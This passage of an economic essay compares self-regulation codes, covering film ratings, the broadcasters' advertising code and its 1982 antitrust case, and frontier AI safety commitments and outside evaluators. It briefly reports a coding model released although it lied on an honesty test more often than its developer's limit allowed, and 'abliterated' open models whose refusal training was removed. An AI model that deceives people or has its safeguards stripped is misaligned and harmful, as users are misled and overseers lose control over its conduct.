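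A company in Maljack's position today would probably not reach a court. The 2020 rules require anyone who submits a film to take disputes about its rating to mediation and then to binding private arbitration in Los Angeles. Anyone who sues instead must pay the other side's legal costs, whatever the result. Outsiders who sue face a different obstacle, the association's defence that ratings are opinions. A federal judge accepted that defence in a class action arguing that the raters should not give youth ratings to films with smoking, according to UCSF, a university whose researchers study smoking in films.

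### New rules and home viewing

The association has answered some older complaints. *This editorial is not yet rated* (Los Angeles Times, 2006) described a documentary in which a former rater said the raters received no guidelines or training. The 2020 rules require a training curriculum and allow a company to cite similar films in its appeal. However, the company must name them in advance, and the board must disregard a comparison if, for example, its members have not seen all of the other film. Better training could reduce a halo effect, but it would not give an independent a studio's experience in making cuts.

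Streaming has probably weakened the ratings more than any of these changes. Even members must submit only films intended for theatrical release, which the rules define as a paid run of at least seven days, so they need not submit a film made only for streaming. The ratings still influence parents. The Motion Picture Association's *American Parents Views on Movie Ratings 2025* (2026), a survey of 1,502 parents about viewing at home and in theatres, found that nearly all of them used the ratings to choose films for their children. The result is plausible, although the association has an interest in it.

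At home, an R rating may put parents off, but no ticket seller turns teenagers away. The 76% gap in box-office earnings is therefore a poor measure of what an R rating costs a film that makes most of its money from streaming. Independents that still depend on theatres have gained much less from the shift to streaming.

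## Broadcasters' limits on advertising

Like the film and comics codes, the rules of the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) covered content, but its television code also limited how much advertising a station could sell. A joint limit on sales can hurt buyers without favouring one seller over another, as with the taxi medallions. The US government sued the NAB over this kind of harm in 1979.

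### What the code limited

Any television station could subscribe to the code and display its Seal of Good Practice, whether or not it belonged to the NAB. Subscribers made up more than 65% of commercial stations in 1978 and accounted for an estimated 85% of viewing, as federal judge Greene (1982) noted in *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters*.

The code capped the minutes in each hour that a station could give to commercials and promotions, the number of interruptions in a programme, and the number of announcements in a row. The table shows the limits in the code's 1981 edition, taken from the appendix to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (1982). Affiliates, unlike independents, are stations with a contract to carry a network's programmes.

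| | Network affiliates | Independent stations |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per hour, prime time | 9.5, plus 0.5 for promotions | 14 |
| Minutes per hour, other times | 16 | 16 |
| Minutes per hour, children's weekend programmes | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Minutes per hour, children's weekday programmes | 12 | 12 |
| Interruptions in a one-hour prime-time programme | 4 (5 for variety shows) | 6, or 7 with no commercials between programmes |
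| Announcements in a row during a programme | 5, of which 4 could be commercials | 4, or up to 7 in programmes of an hour or more |

The multiple-product rule barred a commercial shorter than 60 seconds from advertising two or more products. It made exceptions for shops and service businesses, and for related products that appeared to the viewer as a single message.

Together, the limits on interruptions and announcements made 30 seconds the effective minimum length of a commercial, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1982) explains. In a one-hour prime-time programme with four interruptions and one station break, an affiliate could show at most 19 commercials, four in each interruption and three in the break. Nineteen 30-second commercials filled exactly the nine and a half minutes allowed, so 15-second commercials would have left half of that time unsold.

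The NAB spent about $770,000 a year on enforcement. Its staff checked a random sample of stations' programme logs, and the association could suspend a subscriber, which then lost the seal. An NAB official testified that the threat of suspension alone helped make stations comply, because they did not want a reputation for defying a respectable scheme. Many stations that had never subscribed also followed the rules.

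The code restricted advertisers more. The NAB told the Federal Trade Commission that national advertisers' commercials had to comply with it to air on the networks. Advertisers needed airtime from the same broadcasters who wrote the code, whereas film producers depended on theatres and comics publishers on wholesalers.

### How a cap raises the price of time

Suppose three networks sell advertising in the same hour. When each sells 12 minutes, a minute costs $120,000, and each minute any of them withdraws raises that price by $10,000.

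| | Price of a minute | Revenue of a network selling 9.5 minutes | Revenue of a network selling 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three sell 12 minutes | $120,000 | none does | $1.44 million |
| One network cuts to 9.5 | $145,000 | $1.38 million | $1.74 million |
| All three cut to 9.5 | $195,000 | $1.85 million | none does |

A network that cuts its advertising alone loses money, while its competitors gain from the higher price. If all three cut together, each earns about $410,000 more, and advertisers pay $5.6 million for 28.5 minutes instead of $4.3 million for 36. The networks also need some way to enforce the agreement, because one that went back to 12 minutes while the others kept to 9.5 would earn more, $2.04 million.

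The cap has this effect only if the networks would otherwise sell more than nine and a half minutes an hour. Other pressures might have held them to that limit without the code. A network that shows too many commercials may lose viewers, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses stations, had a guideline of 16 minutes an hour.

Some testimony suggested that the limits affected advertising prices. In 1963 a vice-president of NBC told a congressional hearing that the amount of time available for commercials governed the rates. The NAB's lawyer conceded in 1979 that the code affected prices, but only in the sense that "everything has an impact on price". Neither statement shows how large the effect was.

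### The cost of advertising a second product

The multiple-product rule could keep a small company's new product off television. Suppose 30 seconds on a popular programme cost $100,000 and 60 seconds cost $200,000. A small company sells a successful shampoo and wants to launch a sugar substitute. Without the rule, it could split a 30-second commercial between them, at $50,000 each. Under the rule, it would have to spend $200,000 to advertise both or leave out the sugar substitute.

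A large competitor can buy the 60 seconds and divide them among four products, again at $50,000 each. One of the four might be a rival sugar substitute. Greene made the same point in his opinion, and wrote that 60 seconds on a highly rated network programme actually cost well over $100,000 more than 30 seconds.

Two makers of hair products, Helene Curtis and Alberto-Culver, had warned the NAB about this in 1964, when it was considering a complete ban on advertising several products in one commercial. Helene Curtis's lawyer said that the ban would penalise small television advertisers. Alberto-Culver's president added that companies used a profitable product to help pay for introducing a new one, and that newspapers and magazines did not limit advertisements to one product. The NAB adopted the 60-second rule instead.

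The NAB defended the rule as a way to reduce clutter, meaning too many separate messages in a row. Greene replied that two products in 30 seconds create no more clutter than four in 60. He overlooked that the 1981 edition counted a 60-second commercial for unrelated products as two or more announcements towards the limit on announcements in a row, so a station that sold one used up more of its allowance. Advertisers could still buy these commercials, but not if they could afford only 30 seconds.

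Alberto-Culver's later experience supports the claim that the restriction mattered. In 1982 the company tested 30-second commercials that gave two products 15 seconds each. The Los Angeles Times' *Firms Experiment With Shorter TV Commercials* reports that sales rose in the test markets and that brands that could not afford a full 30 seconds got on television. In March 1982 Greene had ordered the NAB to drop its rule, but the networks relented only in 1983, after a legal dispute involving CBS. The Christian Science Monitor's *Despite good rates news, TV uneasy about trend toward short ads* quotes an Alberto-Culver vice-president as saying that some products would otherwise have been forced off television. This evidence comes from one interested company and doesn't show how many smaller firms had given up on television.

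### The government's case

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (1979) alleged that the NAB and its members had conspired since 1952 to restrict advertising time and suppress price competition. Stations earned more than $3.6 billion from advertising in 1977, and the networks earned more than $3.2 billion. The complaint described the limits on advertising minutes, interruptions and consecutive announcements. It did not mention the multiple-product rule, the only rule the government defeated in court.

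Both sides asked Greene to decide the case without a trial. In March 1982 he ruled that the multiple-product rule was illegal per se, which meant that the NAB could not defend it by pointing to its benefits. The rule forced advertisers to buy more time than they wanted, which raised demand and the price. Greene relied on an earlier case in which macaroni makers had agreed on a standard recipe to reduce their demand for durum wheat and push its price down. He also compared the rule to tying, in which a seller makes customers take something they don't want to get something they do.

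He refused to apply the per se rule to the limits on minutes. Agreements to restrict supply are normally illegal in themselves because less supply almost always means higher prices. But the supply of broadcast advertising was already limited by the number of frequencies, the 60 minutes in an hour, and the requirement that a station serve the public interest to keep its licence. A trial would have to establish whether the code or these other limits limited the amount of advertising, and whether the code had more than a trivial effect on price.

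Greene suggested that the government could try to show that stations outside the code charged less for comparable time, and that the NAB could try to show that those stations carried as much advertising as subscribers did. Both comparisons would have been hard to interpret. Stations outside the code were probably smaller and less often affiliated with a network, and many of them followed the code's limits anyway. If they charged the same as subscribers, the code might have had no effect on prices, or it might have raised prices at all stations.

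The limits on interruptions also needed a trial, because a standard format can either help or hurt competition. When every station sells the same thing, customers can compare prices more easily, but sellers can also coordinate them more easily. Neither side had offered much evidence on which effect was larger.

### The broadcasters' defence

The NAB argued that the code was voluntary and therefore not the kind of agreement that antitrust law covers. It cited two film cases, Howard Hughes's suit over the seal for *The Outlaw* and the suit over the X rating for *Tropic of Cancer*. Greene answered that the courts in those cases had considered whether there was a boycott, not whether there was an agreement. He pointed out that most price-fixing agreements are voluntary too, since no court would enforce them.

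The NAB mainly argued that the limits served the public. It said that without them, stations would show far more advertising or the FCC would have to regulate. The government replied that competition for viewers would keep advertising down, and that the FCC could regulate if it didn't.

Each side's argument was hard to reconcile with the rest of its case. The government's main complaint was that the code reduced the supply of advertising time, but the code had hardly done so if competition would restrain advertising just as well. The NAB denied that the code reduced the supply, but the code had done so if ending it would bring many more commercials.

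Greene did not have to decide which prediction was right. In 1978 the Supreme Court had ruled against an engineers' association that banned competitive bidding, which the association said led to unsafe work. The Court held that competitors may not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Congress can make exceptions, as it had for insurance, but courts can't. A court could also reject a safety defense from AI developers that agreed among themselves to slow their work.

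This rule makes no exception for a code that restricts competition but does more good than harm. Its rationale is that an industry is badly placed to judge when the public would benefit from less competition in that industry. The NAB, for example, said in its manual on self-regulation that the code supported the sales departments' revenue, and its staff noted in 1963 that an 80-second break offered some broadcasters "better revenue possibilities" than a 70-second one. NAB officials swore that they had wanted only to protect viewers from excessive advertising. Greene left the question of purpose for the trial.

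### How the code ended

The NAB appealed in May 1982, and in July the two sides settled without a trial. Under the consent decree that Greene approved on 23 November, the NAB cancelled all the rules the government had challenged. For ten years it could not adopt, enforce or suggest limits on the quantity, length or placement of television advertising, or on the number of products in a commercial. Stations could still set their own limits, and could jointly ask Congress or the FCC for rules that applied to everyone.

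In return, the government promised not to oppose the NAB's request to have the March ruling vacated (cancelled). Advertisers could have sued for three times their losses, and the settlement made it unlikely they could use the ruling as evidence. In the memorandum approving the decree, also titled *United States v. National Ass'n of Broadcasters* (1982), Greene called such plaintiffs hypothetical because none had come forward during the 60-day comment period. Their silence is weak evidence that nobody had been harmed, since the decree already gave advertisers what they wanted for the future.

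The decree did not affect the code's standards on programme content or on deceptive and health-related advertising. But in January 1983 the NAB's executive committee recommended closing the bureau that oversaw the content of commercials, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Commercials unlimited*. Broadcasters said at the time that most stations were still following the old standards. Some radio stations had recently accepted or considered liquor advertising, and backed down only after a public outcry.

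### Who was protected from whom

The incumbents used the code's limits on advertising minutes to protect the prices they charged their customers. Greene noted that no competitor had brought the case and that the alleged victims were advertisers and viewers. The government's complaint also did not list the exclusion of new stations among the harms.

The code could have done little to keep new stations out, because federal licences already did that. By 1983 broadcasters were using more than 90% of the available channels in the largest cities, according to an FCC study that the Monitor cited. A company starting a station there needed an unused channel, which no change in the code would have provided.

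The code also let independent stations, the established networks' most obvious rivals, sell 14 minutes of advertising an hour in prime time, nearly 50% more than affiliates. The association would hardly have given them a higher limit if it had been trying to weaken them. Independents had smaller audiences and presumably earned less from each minute, so they may have been unwilling to subscribe to the code without a higher limit.

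Many stations didn't subscribe to the code. In the fifty largest markets, over 93% of affiliates had joined but only about 77% of all stations had, so the share among non-affiliates must have been lower still. A station that stayed out could sell as many minutes as the FCC and its viewers would tolerate, at prices the subscribers had helped to raise. A joint limit on output therefore tends to help competitors outside it, unlike a code that raises rivals' costs.

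Two features of the code may still have hurt smaller stations. In a 1965 NAB survey, some advertisers said that they preferred stations that subscribed, so stations that did not would have lost some business. The rules on format also made it harder for an independent to offer something different. An independent that showed a one-hour prime-time programme with a single interruption could have sold its full 14 minutes only by running seven two-minute commercials, which were far longer than usual. It also could not make up for a commercial-free hour by selling more than 14 minutes in another prime-time hour. These rules did restrict how a newcomer could compete, but much less than a ban on its main product would have.

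The clearest barrier to entry was in the markets for shampoo and sweeteners. The multiple-product rule made it more expensive for small companies to launch products against large ones, and in approving the decree Greene wrote that the rule had unfairly favoured companies with larger advertising budgets. The broadcasters, not the large consumer-goods companies, wrote the rule, and they gained by selling more advertising time. A code can apparently protect incumbents in another industry even when they did nothing to bring it about.

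### Advertising after 1982

The networks said the decree would not immediately affect how much advertising they carried, and that any change was more likely to come from independents, The Press (1982) reported in *U.S. removes restriction on adverts*. But by 1998 commercials, promotions and public service announcements took up 15 minutes and 44 seconds of each prime-time hour on network television, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prime-Time TV 'Clutter' at All-Time High* (1999). The code had allowed affiliates 10 minutes, including promotions. A year later even CBS, the network with the least non-programme time, averaged 16 minutes and 32 seconds, the Los Angeles Times (2000) reported.

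The two counts are not exactly comparable, because the code exempted public service announcements and the later figures include them. Those announcements probably explain only a small part of the gap of nearly six minutes.

The increase favours the NAB's prediction over the government's. It also supports the government's original complaint, since a limit that held advertising down for years must have restricted supply. But other changes during those 16 years may have contributed to the increase. The FCC deregulated commercial television in 1984, and cable channels took viewers and changed what advertisers would pay. The networks might also have asked the NAB for higher limits if the code had survived.

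*Trends in US prime-time television food advertising* (Byrd-Bredbenner and Grasso, 2000) covers a longer period, three decades, and reports that the number of commercials in a prime-time hour rose by an average of 1.4 a year. That estimate comes from a single straight line fitted to the whole period, so it can't show whether the increase sped up after 1982. Replacing one 30-second commercial with two of 15 seconds would also raise the count without adding advertising time. Neither this study nor the figures on minutes includes prices, the subject of the lawsuit.

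By the late 1990s, some of the buyers the government had set out to help were complaining of too much advertising. The two trade groups that published the 1998 figures represent advertisers and their agencies, and media buyers said clutter drove viewers away and made each commercial less memorable. If so, part of the higher price under the code may have paid for more effective advertising time. However, a network already has a reason to cut back on its own if crowded breaks make its commercials less effective. A joint limit improves on this only if one network's clutter also drives viewers away from the others, for example by making them watch less television altogether.

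### Limits on children's advertising

The strongest objection to the decree came from Action for Children's Television, a campaign group, which asked Greene to let the NAB keep its limits on advertising minutes in children's programmes and the multiple-product rule as it applied to children. A weekend hour of children's programmes could carry nine and a half minutes of advertising and promotions, while an affiliate could carry 16 minutes in an ordinary daytime hour.

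The FCC had relied on these limits. In 1974 it said they were comparable to the standards it would have considered adopting by rule if the industry had not acted. The code therefore limited children's advertising without a federal rule, which is roughly what defenders of self-regulation say it does in general. When the NAB cancelled the code, there was no federal rule to take its place.

Greene was sympathetic but replied that antitrust law did not let him preserve a restriction on supply just because its aim was good. He pointed out that individual stations could still limit children's advertising, that campaigners could press them to do so, and that the FCC seemed to have the authority to act. He also noted that no evidence showed every subscriber had used all the advertising time the code allowed, which he took as a sign that stations could restrain themselves.

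That restraint is less reliable in children's television. It depends on viewers switching off when they have seen too many commercials, and young children may be less likely than adults to do so. A station that cut its children's advertising when others did not would also lose revenue to competitors, as in the example of the three networks. Congress eventually limited advertising in children's programs to 10.5 minutes an hour on weekends and 12 on weekdays in the Children's Television Act of 1990. The weekend limit was a minute looser than the code's and the weekday limit was the same, but the law applied to every commercial station, including those that had never subscribed to the code.

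## What frontier AI safety commitments cost and whom they reach

Film, comics and broadcasting each had a single trade association that ran its code. The developers of the most powerful AI models have no such body, but since 2023 they have made voluntary public promises to test their models, protect them from theft, report on them and sometimes withhold them. These safety commitments could protect the largest developers from competition, as earlier codes protected some studios and publishers, but only if they burdened smaller rivals more heavily and there were some way to impose them on companies that never made them.

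### What the companies promised

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made a set of commitments at the White House. The Biden administration was drafting an executive order on AI, so the companies had reason to expect regulation. They promised to have their own staff and outsiders test models before release, report publicly on what the models could do, develop ways of marking AI-generated content, and protect unreleased model weights, the trained numbers that make a model work.

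At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a larger group of companies promised to publish safety frameworks. A framework names the severe harms a model might cause, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, sets a threshold at which each risk becomes intolerable, and lists the safeguards the company will apply. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules and proposals by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 20 signatories. CSIS ranks the Seoul commitments among the lightest of the nine and thinks this probably reflects negotiations with the companies before the summit.

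The signatories vary widely in size. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Samsung are among the world's largest companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are much younger but no longer small, and investors recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Cohere of Canada and Mistral AI of France are far smaller. Zhipu, a Chinese competitor of the American companies, also signed.

Each company writes its own framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, counted 12 companies that had published one by May 2025, fewer than had signed the commitments. The examples below come from Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, which tracks changes to and violations of AI companies' safety policies.

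| Company | What triggers a duty | What the company must then do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High" capability in cybersecurity | Apply safeguards, including some against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions |
| Google | An update with significant new capabilities or much better performance | Run new safety evaluations |
| xAI | A model that lies more than 50% of the time on an honesty test called MASK | Not deploy it |
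| Anthropic, until February 2026 | A specified dangerous capability | Apply matching safeguards or pause |

Thresholds like these exempt most small companies, because a start-up that builds an app on another company's model never reaches them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) makes this argument for legal thresholds, which confine the higher compliance costs to a few developers that can afford them. New York's law on frontier models also puts developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue in a separate category, as DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The Comics Code, by contrast, applied to every title a member published. But a threshold based on capability alone doesn't exempt a small company that trains a very capable model.

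### What testing and audits cost

For any company that can train a model, running it through a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, is cheap. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the average cost of an evaluation ranged from $13 on the cheapest benchmark to over $450 on the most expensive. The researchers left one costly model out of the most expensive benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports several hundred dollars for one pass through a common set of software tasks and over $2,200 for the costliest model on another set. At that price, fifty passes would cost $110,000.

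Such prices can be a burden for small academic groups, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025), but hardly for a company with a training budget in the millions. These benchmarks mostly measure ordinary skills such as fixing software. Testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon also requires specialists, whose time probably costs more than the computing.

Outside audits probably cost far more, because they require experts who can examine a company's confidential records and interview its staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of audit. At the higher levels, auditors rely less on the company's own statements and check more of its systems and decisions, which presumably costs more. The paper recommends the lowest level for all frontier developers and the second for the most advanced, so audit costs would rise with capability.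 Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they know the work but may also gain from more of it.

Homewood and colleagues warn that some of the cost of an outside review, such as managers' time, is the same whatever the review's scope, so smaller companies may find a review too expensive. A company can save money by having an accounting firm check only its published policies and organisation charts, but outsiders would learn very little from it.

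Paperwork adds to the cost. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, reports asking several chatbots how long a frontier developer would need to comply with New York's bill as it stood in June 2025. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $100 an hour, about the wage that California's economists assumed for lawyers, the highest first-year estimate comes to $281,000.

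Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, and official estimates aren't much better. The US government estimated that a proposed reporting rule for advanced AI would take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that trade groups called this far too low, and that one executive guessed companies would pay between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. Both estimates concern legal duties, which may require more paperwork than a voluntary promise.

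The table compares three hypothetical audit prices with the budgets of two developers. The large one has revenue of $20 billion, roughly Anthropic's reported yearly rate in early 2026. It spends $1 billion on a training run, which is what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted frontier models would cost in 2024, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The small developer, which is invented, has revenue of $20 million and spends $10 million on training, about a quarter of the same paper's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.

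| Yearly audit cost | Large developer: share of revenue | Large developer: share of training run | Small developer: share of revenue | Small developer: share of training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 0.0015% | 0.03% | 1.5% | 3% |
| $1 million | 0.005% | 0.1% | 5% | 10% |
| $3 million | 0.015% | 0.3% | 15% | 30% |

The small developer's burden is a thousand times heavier as a share of revenue, but it would probably never need the most expensive audit, because a $10 million training run is unlikely to produce a frontier model. A better test is a mid-sized developer with $200 million in revenue and a $100 million training run, which would spend 1.5% of its revenue on the $3 million audit. That would be a significant expense, but the training run would be a much bigger obstacle to entering the market.

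Mark Thomas, a law student who wants Congress to give an industry body power over AI developers, makes a similar point in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026). He argues that compliance costs are "not a meaningful moat" because frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing. This seems right for paperwork, and for audits if they cost no more than a few million dollars a year. It is less clearly right for security, which none of these figures covers. Protecting weights from skilled thieves may cost far more than an audit, and a small company needs overnight monitoring for intruders as much as a large one does.

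### The billion dollars for Accenture

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic to test its models and safeguards. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* describes the arrangement as Anthropic paying Accenture $1 billion over five years, and argues that such burdens will kill off new companies.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in "building capacity in this area", according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The joint press release from Accenture describes the same money more loosely, as investment in AI safety. Neither company has announced a fee of that size. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, but the announcements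 don't include the amount.

If Anthropic spends $200 million a year, that is 1% of its revenue at the early 2026 rate, and less now that the company has grown. For the hypothetical small developer, it would be ten years' revenue. No rule requires other companies to match this spending, though Amodei has urged other frontier companies to take in embedded evaluators too. In the long run, Anthropic would prefer evaluators to be paid from pooled or government funds. A pool that collected contributions in proportion to revenue, like the film raters' sliding fees, would spare small developers, while a flat contribution would take a larger share of their revenue than of a large company's.

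### A promise that binds only its signer

The largest cost of a commitment is probably delay. If a new model would earn $300 million a month and its developer holds it back for two months to add safeguards, the developer gives up $600 million, 200 times the price of a $3 million audit. It may also permanently lose some customers to a rival that didn't wait. Unlike an audit fee, this loss grows with sales. It also falls first on the company that reaches a threshold first, usually one of the leaders. A promise to pause is therefore a poor way to keep small rivals out, as long as only the leaders make it.

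Anthropic had made the strongest promise of this type. In February 2026 it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed the commitment to pause if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to those capabilities could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

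Both men work for Anthropic and had a reason to present the change as unavoidable. But outsiders had predicted it. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that companies would drop such policies once they became inconvenient, because their investors and computing suppliers would not tolerate promises that cut into returns.

Gallagher describes lapses at three other companies:

- OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and rated it "High" in cybersecurity, but acknowledged that its safeguards might not appear to meet its framework's standard. It said that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards in question applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods.
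- Google updated a mode of its Gemini 3 model that month, and the score on a reasoning test rose from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro to 84.6%. Asked about new risk evaluations, it first pointed to those of the older model, then said it had run additional ones. A week later it released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Gallagher suspects users had already been getting.
- xAI published its framework six months late. One week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9% on the test where anything above 50% was supposed to prevent deployment. It said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

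The Midas Project is a critic of these companies, and two of the three cases depend on how a framework is interpreted. xAI's is harder to excuse, since its framework contained a plain number. Together the cases suggest that such commitments resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in its early years. The commitments place little burden on a company that can reinterpret them on release day, and none on companies that never made them.

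Signers do get something in return. Homewood and colleagues expect a company that submits to outside reviews to earn a better reputation with customers, much as publishers hoped the comics seal would reassure parents. The promises may also hold off legislation, though they did not in New York. Alex Bores, who sponsored the state's law, said companies' failure to honour the spirit of their 2023 commitments motivated it, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.

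### Who could turn a developer away

A commitment could still become a barrier to entry if a company that developers depend on required it. The Frontier Model Forum, the closest thing to a trade association, coordinates risk management among its members. According to Thomas, every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to it, but it has no legal authority and membership is voluntary.

Cloud providers look most like the film studios' theatres. They rent developers the computers used to train and run models, and the biggest also have a financial interest in particular developers. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, booked about $28.7 billion in unrealised gains related to AI. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the source of these figures, argues that the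 developers' cooperation on safety could also limit competition.

A cloud provider that refused to serve developers without safety commitments would be copying the studios' promise not to distribute films without a seal. Neither AI Central nor The American Conservative, the two publications that make the cartel argument most directly, names a provider that has done this. The case of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had not signed the Seoul commitments, suggests the opposite, since Microsoft and Amazon both began offering one of its models on their cloud services in January 2025. But offering a rival's finished model is easier than renting the rival scarce computers for training, so the case doesn't settle what a provider would do if capacity ran short.

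AI Central also claims that a company that helps set safety thresholds can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market. This objection would be serious if developers shared one set of enforced thresholds, but their frameworks differ, and each company decides for itself whether it has met its own thresholds.

Large customers could have a similar effect without any agreement among developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, with stricter rules for defence and health. If governments did this, a developer that couldn't afford an audit would lose those sales. Private buyers might also favour audited developers, much as websites kept their largest vendors after the European privacy law took effect. A bank choosing between two similar models may well pick the one with an audit report, even if the other is just as safe.

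Restricting access to a model is a different kind of exclusion. Organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing use its Mythos model to look for security holes in critical infrastructure. According to AI Central, members get exclusive access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic describes as far more capable than any public model. An April 2026 analysis in ProMarket argued that the arrangement might break US antitrust law.

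Glasswing is most likely to hurt software makers outside the group, which can't check their products with a tool their competitors have. The broadcasters' multiple-product rule similarly harmed competition in the markets for shampoo and sweeteners. Anthropic also has a safety reason to limit access, since attackers could use the tool to find the same vulnerabilities as defenders. AI Central doesn't suggest that members had to adopt safety commitments.

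### Whether the evaluators are independent

An evaluator could become a gatekeeper if buyers or governments came to expect its approval. The best-known candidate is METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and what dangers they might pose. In September 2026, Amodei named it as a suitable outsider to work inside AI companies. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to get access similar to an employee's.

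Anthropic has given the outside evaluator METR fairly generous terms. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, says that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit with less access, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

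Critics doubt that METR is independent enough for the job. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that its staff include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that several of its main funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on AI risk. METR refuses money from the companies whose models it evaluates and from their employees, but the companies give it large amounts of free use of their models. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes this disclosure and argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to step aside.

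A writer on Substack alleges that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund METR through the foundations he supports. Protos repeats the allegation in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* but says it has not evaluated whether it is true. The head of Coefficient Giving, one of the organisations named, wrote that it did not receive the shares.

The ties extend beyond METR. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that published an open letter on how embedded evaluators should work. The letter asks companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman finds the same people on several members' boards and staff, and traces the growth of many of the organisations to effective altruist money. Some overlap is unavoidable in a field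 this small, but it means the twelve members' opinions are not fully independent of one another.

Accenture has a more ordinary conflict of interest. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). With yearly revenue of about $70 billion, Accenture hardly depends on Anthropic's fees, but it has a reason to stay on good terms with an important supplier.

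If these doubts are justified, the main result would be lax treatment of Anthropic, which is the danger of letting brokers police themselves. Lax treatment does not exclude anyone. An evaluator friendly to Anthropic would hurt a rival only if the rival needed that evaluator's approval. METR can't stop anyone from releasing a model, and Gyges complains that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has over it.

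A shortage of evaluators is a more realistic threat to newcomers. Few organisations can do this work, and Brundage and colleagues list rapidly increasing their number among the most urgent needs. If customers began asking for a report from METR, a newcomer might have to wait, whereas the largest developers already have a relationship with it. Accenture's agreement at least leaves the firm free to work for other developers.

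### Open-weight models

Many safeguards work only while the developer keeps a model on its own computers, where it can watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up these controls. Others can then undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, and many of these "abliterated" versions are available to download, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. A framework that requires such controls above a threshold therefore comes close to banning open release above it.

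Some proposals would have directly burdened open models. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and its derivatives, which they can't do to copies on other people's computers. CSIS notes that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes this provision. Brundage and colleagues propose audits that would also cover open models, because their definition of a frontier system includes any that is no more than a year behind the best.

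The effect on developers of open models is the closest parallel between AI and the Comics Code, which hurt specialised publishers more than broad ones. A broad developer such as Google could stop releasing open models and keep selling access to closed ones, but a company whose customers choose it because they can run its models themselves would lose what sets it apart.

An article in The American Conservative raises the possibility that open models are the real target of Amodei's proposals. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that calls to slow frontier AI came at a "very suspicious" time, just as Chinese open models were undercutting American ones on price, but she also believes the companies genuinely worry about the risks. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks many of the safety views are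 sincere but does not want governments to let the companies "form a safety cartel".

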